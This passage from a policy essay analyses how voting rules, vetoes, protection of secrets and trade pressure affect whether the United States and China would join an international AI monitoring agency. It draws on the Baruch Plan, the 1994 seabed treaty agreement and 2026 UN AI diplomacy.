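The capability rule moves some of the contest over who leads the agency to the panel of scientists. If China's partners could fill the list with three candidates hostile to the United States, striking one name would give it little protection. The assembly could reduce that risk by requiring at least eight of the ten panel members to approve each name. On balance, the capability rule seems the better way to choose a head, even if the agency uses weighted votes for other decisions.

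## Getting the leading AI states to join and accept being outvoted

The Brazilian in the last example would take office even though the United States and China had both voted for someone else. Governments that expect to lose votes like that may decide not to join the agency.

Each government compares what membership is worth under a given voting rule with what staying out is worth. In rough terms:

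**Value of joining = benefit from the agency − cost of inspections − (chance of losing an important vote × loss from that vote)**

A state that stays out of the agency keeps its secrets and can train any AI system it likes. It also gains from other countries' restraint, unless they penalise it for staying out.

Suppose the US government scores the benefits and harms of joining the agency. If China joins and inspectors can enter Chinese data centres, the agency is worth 100 points to the United States. Opening its own data centres to inspectors subtracts 30. Under a rule with no vetoes, the United States also has a 50% chance of losing a vote that would subtract another 100, perhaps because inspectors would see a company's secrets. Joining is then worth 100 − 30 − (0.5 × 100) = 20 points. Staying out is worth 30, so the United States refuses to join.

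| Arrangement | Benefit | Inspection cost | Expected loss from votes | Value of joining | Value of staying out | US choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vetoes | 100 | 30 | 50 | 20 | 30 | Stays out |
| Vetoes for the United States and China | 70 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 30 | Joins |
| No vetoes, but strong protection for secrets | 100 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 30 | Joins |
| No vetoes, and members stop selling chip-making equipment to outsiders | 100 | 30 | 50 | 20 | 10 | Joins |
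| No vetoes, and China stays out | 40 | 30 | 50 | −40 | 30 | Stays out |

A veto would remove the United States' risk of being outvoted, but China would have one too and could use it to keep inspectors out, so the benefit to the United States falls to 70. Protecting secrets instead cuts the loss from being outvoted from 100 to 60. The United States values the two arrangements equally. Other countries should prefer protecting secrets, because inspections could still go ahead.

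The ban on sales gives the United States a reason to join only by making it worse to stay out. The United States would therefore have a reason to leave as soon as the other members stopped enforcing the ban.

The last row is the most difficult for anyone designing a voting rule. If China stays out, joining is worth only 10 to the United States, even with no chance of losing a vote. Wagman (2026) similarly argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

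These scores are invented, and a real government would dispute all of them. If American officials thought they were about to pull decisively ahead, they might value staying out at 50, and then no arrangement in the table would bring them in. A serious accident could make them more willing to join.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it proposed an international authority to control the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry everywhere. The authority would own or manage uranium mines and the plants that make bomb material, and its inspectors could enter any country. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the controls were working. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan at the UN, added that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a state that broke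 the rules.

Five days later, the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order. It wanted a treaty that banned atomic weapons and required all existing bombs to be destroyed within three months, with controls to follow. It also insisted on keeping the veto. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

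The Soviet Union could easily have been outvoted if it had given up the veto, because governments friendly to the United States held most of the votes in the UN. Staying out was also fairly attractive, since Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945. He might have refused to join under any voting rule, so the veto may not have decided the outcome.

China is now in a somewhat similar position. A limit on training runs would let the United States keep the models it has, much as it would have kept its bombs while the controls were being tested. But the gap is far smaller this time, since China already has frontier developers.

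The United States has also changed its position on vetoes as its chances of being in the majority have fallen. In 1946 it could expect to win most votes and wanted no veto on penalties. It has now lost a General Assembly vote on AI by 117 to 2, so majority rule looks much more dangerous to it.

### The seabed treaty's new voting rules

The International Seabed Authority licenses mining on the ocean floor beyond any country's waters. It was founded by a 1982 treaty, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Ronald Reagan refused to sign the treaty because of its mining rules, and most other industrial countries signed but delayed ratifying it. Talks to win them over began in 1990 and produced a second agreement in 1994, which overrides the original wherever the two conflict.

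Oxman (1994), in *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention*, sets the American objections beside the changes. The main ones on voting were:

| American objection | Change in 1994 |
|---|---|
| An assembly with one vote per state would make policy | The assembly shares that power with a council of 36 states. On budgets and anything else within the council's powers, it can only accept the council's recommendations or send them back |
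| The United States had no guaranteed council seat | One seat belongs to the state that had the largest economy when the Convention took effect, which was the United States |
| The United States had too little influence on the council | The council has separate chambers for states with particular interests. A two-thirds vote fails if a majority in any chamber opposes it |

Three of the chambers have four members each, and Oxman expected the industrial countries to control two of them. Any three states in one of these chambers can block most important decisions, but the United States can't do so alone. The biggest contributors to the budget also got seats on a finance committee that decides by consensus.

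Besides changing the voting rules, the 1994 agreement dropped limits on how much companies could mine and a requirement that they hand over their technology. Also under the agreement, an application for a mining licence normally succeeds after 60 days unless the council rejects it, so three industrial states in one chamber can protect an applicant.

The General Assembly adopted the agreement by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. Russia abstained because it thought the terms for early investors favoured the United States. The American government signed, and so accepted a system in which other states could outvote it. But ratification needs the support of two-thirds of the US Senate, and more than three decades later the United States still has not ratified the agreement.

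Forethought attributes the American absence to the lack of weighted voting. This is hard to reconcile with the United States signing the 1994 Agreement, and the obstacle since then has been the Senate. American opponents do still object to the voting rules, however. UNCLOS Debate's *1994 Agreement does not give U.S. a true veto* points out that the council needs consensus only for certain decisions, such as rules on exploration and mining. It adds that a simple majority could classify an apparently important question as procedural, and then settle it by another simple majority.

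Developing countries therefore gave up a good deal without getting American ratification in return. The United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* even let states take part provisionally before ratifying, and the United States did so until 1998. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under American law for mining the international seabed without the Authority's permission.

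An AI agency's charter could make special voting rights conditional on ratification. A leading AI state might get a reserved seat for five years, lose it if its legislature had not approved the treaty by then, and regain it on ratifying. This would at least stop a state from holding special rights indefinitely under a treaty its legislature never approved.

The 1994 agreement's condition for taking full effect is also worth copying. Forty states had to consent first, including at least seven from a named group with interests in seabed mining, and five of those seven had to be developed countries. If an AI charter took effect only once both the United States and China had ratified it, neither would have to accept limits alone. Either could then prevent the agency from starting, but an agency without one of them would be worth little to the other.

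### The vote on the UN's scientific panel

The United States opposed even the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is much weaker than a monitoring agency would be. The panel reviews existing research and publishes reports, but it can't inspect a company or limit a training run.

The panel has 40 members serving three-year terms. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, nominated them after three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. Two members are American and two Chinese. Most are AI experts, but one, Maria Ressa, is a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

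In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel by 117 votes to 2, according to AP. China, Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, while the United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia abstained, as did Ukraine, because it objected to a Russian member of the panel. Another 72 countries did not vote.

The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and complained that the selection had not been transparent. She objected more broadly to sharing authority over AI with bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and said the United States would work with "like-minded nations" instead.

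A better selection process might have answered the complaint about transparency, but not the broader objection, which would apply even more strongly to an agency with inspectors. But voting against the panel had few consequences for the United States, which knew it would lose, and the panel could work without US support. A government deciding whether to stay out of a trade or inspection agreement would have more to consider.

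Other countries also disagreed about who should control the panel. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, describes the negotiations in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to guide the panel's administration and have more say in nominating experts. Rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Both groups wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, but four of the panel's 40 experts work mainly for large American technology companies.

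### The American and Chinese positions in late 2026

On 19 November 2026, shortly before meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Donald Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it. He also said AI had some bad elements that needed careful management, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

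His own policies rely mostly on voluntary measures. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that lets developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. The order rejects compulsory licensing.

The United States does join international AI groups that it leads. On 15 November, the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. This arrangement is much closer to OpenAI's idea of a US-led forum than to an agency with equal votes.

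China sounds more willing. Xi said in the summer that AI should always remain under human control, and called for more laws, monitoring and early-warning systems. In November he told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI, according to Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But these statements don't commit China to anything specific. By early December neither government had publicly offered to join a monitoring agency that could outvote it or send inspectors into its data centres.

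The United States and China have made only modest agreements so far. In September they set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also planned a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo notes that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's results may be close to the most that the relationship allows.

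In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Inspectors have nothing to check if the understanding is only oral.

The United States and China agree more about the risks themselves. GCSP finds that both governments worry about cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. A Chinese framework and a bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress also set similar thresholds for the most powerful models, near 10²⁶ FLOP. Agreement on the dangers would lead each country to expect more benefit from an agency, but it does not reduce either country's fear of being outvoted.

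Domestic pressure could also change American policy. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message, according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026).

### Starting small and widening later

The AI Frontiers article argues that the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies in both countries without waiting for technology that makes cheating impossible. Only two governments would have to agree, so the work could start quickly.

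The charter could then fix the dates on which other states get votes. The board might have seven members after two years and 15 after five, when majority voting would begin. The United States has accepted a gradual loss of control before, in Intelsat. According to Forethought, the United States could have built a satellite system by itself but gave up some control because it wanted the good publicity of an international one.

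The best objection is that the two founding countries would lose power by keeping this promise and are also best placed to break it. They would have hired the staff and written the inspection rules by the time the first new members joined. They could also agree to postpone the date.

The charter could discourage postponement by ending other countries' duties if their seats did not open on time. Countries without votes would then be free to refuse inspections. This would matter to the founders because Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China halted AI development, other developers could catch up in a couple of years. For the same reason, the first new seats couldn't wait much longer than two years.

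Temporary vetoes would work differently, because other countries would sit on the board from the start. The United States and China might each keep a veto for five years while they learned how inspections worked in practice.

A state can agree to majority voting and later resist it, as France did in the European Economic Community. The Community's founding treaty scheduled more majority voting from 1966. In 1965 France, which disliked the change and was in a dispute over farm funding, boycotted most Council meetings for about six months. It returned after the Luxembourg compromise, under which members would try to reach unanimity when a member's very important interests were at stake. In practice, the compromise preserved a national veto for many years.

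A leading AI state could likewise boycott the agency when its veto was about to expire. Ending the vetoes in stages might help, because each change would be too small to justify a boycott. Starting with the budget and appointments would quickly remove the vetoes that a state could use to disable the agency without a public vote on inspections.

### Protecting secrets without blocking inspections

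A narrower veto would cover only security secrets. The United States could stop inspectors from copying a model or entering a room used for military work, but not from entering the data centre.

A government could call almost anything a secret, including the evidence of a breach. The company might say, for example, that it had used the 2.5 million unexplained chip-hours for classified work. If the agency had to accept this, the veto would in practice be a general one.

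Chemical weapons inspections deal with a similar problem through *managed access*. The inspected state may cover equipment or limit where inspectors go, but it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy their concerns in another way. An AI agency could also discourage secrecy by counting any hidden chip-hours against the company's training limit. The company could keep its secret, but the unexplained 2.5 million hours would reduce the computing power it could use in its next declared run. Neither this rule nor any voting rule would restrain a state willing to exceed the limit openly.

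Another option is to give inspected states a separate vote, as in the Seabed Authority's chambers. The four countries with the most compute could form a chamber, and any new training limit would fail if three of them opposed it. Even together, the United States and China would need a third member to block a limit.

This is probably a fairer protection than a veto, but those four countries might all want loose limits because their companies would profit. The chamber would then protect the industry from everyone else. It is better suited to detailed technical rules than to inspections, where the suspected state would have reason to seek support from the chamber's other members. The scheme might also fail to satisfy the US Senate, given the complaint that the seabed chambers don't amount to a real veto.

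Letting members leave easily is a less demanding safeguard against being outvoted. Forethought reports that Western powers joined the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the predecessor of the World Trade Organization, even though members had equal votes. It was mostly a forum for negotiation, and members could easily withdraw. But members of an AI agency would have revealed where their chips are and might have cancelled training runs, so they would be badly exposed if a rival left with that information. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* gives the recent example of Trump taking the United States out of the 2021 agreement on a global minimum corporate tax as soon as he returned to office.

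A long notice period for withdrawal, with inspections continuing until it ended, would reduce the danger to the other members. It would also make joining a bigger commitment, but the agency could not protect the other members without some restriction on leaving.

### Pressure from trading partners and middle powers

Countries that supply the AI industry could make staying out of the agency less attractive. In a December 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, Robert Trager returns to his earlier idea of a body that certifies countries and whose members restrict AI trade with the rest. The Netherlands could withhold its chipmaking machines, Germany its optical equipment, South Korea its memory chips, and Japan and Taiwan their materials.

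Trager's model is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. It began without a treaty, through a short paragraph in a 1989 summit declaration. It has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards. Banks often avoid countries on its blacklist because doing business there could bring them large fines and cut off their access to dollars.

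The threat of losing access to dollars worked because the United States supported it. Using chip exports to press the United States itself would be far harder. Japan, South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands depend on American military protection and buy American AI, so they would probably suffer first. The threat is also weak against China. Bessent says the United States will restrict sales of advanced chips to China anyway, so Chinese companies would lose less by staying out. Offering China more chips in return for inspections might work better, but most of that offer could come only from the United States.

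Countries have used trade before to make others join a new body. To create the World Trade Organization in 1995, the largest traders left the old agreement and entered a new one. Other countries had to follow or lose the benefits of trading with them under the old terms, and some complained of coercion. This precedent is much more useful to a board run by the leading AI states than to one trying to recruit them.

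Trager's body would also send no inspectors. It would check each country's laws and collect data from cloud companies and developers. This makes joining easier, and Trager thinks Washington and Beijing would probably both join. But it could miss a secret run in a government data centre, so it is better as a first step than as a substitute for inspections.

The last option is for other countries to start without the two leading AI states. In September 2026, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The countries included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds. The call is not binding, and the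 United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

Some of these governments have since gone further. A few days later, Singapore proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). In November, Guterres asked countries to create a framework with independent oversight by the end of the following year (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*).

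Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer something like the IAEA within the UN. But he wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the body just because it belongs to the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. His flexibility seems sensible after the American response to the scientific panel.

The coalition could write a charter, train inspectors and test its methods in its own data centres, so that these would be ready if an accident changed minds in Washington or Beijing. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates also signed the American-led declaration in November, so they could carry proposals between the two groups.

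The coalition would be inspecting the wrong places. Countries other than the United States and China have about 18% of the world's AI compute, and many of those with large AI industries did not sign the September call. The coalition's early rules could also make it harder to get the leading AI states to join. The industrial countries took 12 years to get new terms for the seabed treaty, which would be too long for an AI agency. A coalition should therefore leave its final voting rule open until the leading AI states negotiate, even if it settles the technical work at once.

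### Failing to inspect, or failing to be accepted

A representative agency could have 190 members, fair votes and an excellent head but no access to the main developers. It might hold conferences, train officials and inspect small data centres while the most dangerous training runs continued elsewhere. The share of the world's AI compute in facilities that inspectors can enter without special permission is a better measure of the agency's reach than its number of members. If the United States and China stayed out, that share would be 18% at most.

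An agency run by the leading AI states could have the opposite problem. With just two members, it might cover 82% of the compute but only about 21% of the world's people. Other governments might refuse to report their chips, host data centres whose owners wanted to avoid inspection, or set up a competing body. China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the American-led technology group already offer countries an alternative, although neither is a monitoring agency.

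Many developing countries are suspicious of AI safety rules. Renata Dwan, who helped negotiate the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, recalls in Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that some asked whether safety was a way to deny them access to the technology. They feared another Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids the rest from having them. India called that treaty discriminatory, never joined it, and built its own nuclear weapons.

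Dwan sees more agreement on safety now. Even an effective agency could lose that agreement if it enforced a limit against an Indian or Brazilian company while letting American and Chinese companies exceed it. The first such case would probably matter more to other governments than anything in the charter, because they would learn from it whether the inspected states could also lose.
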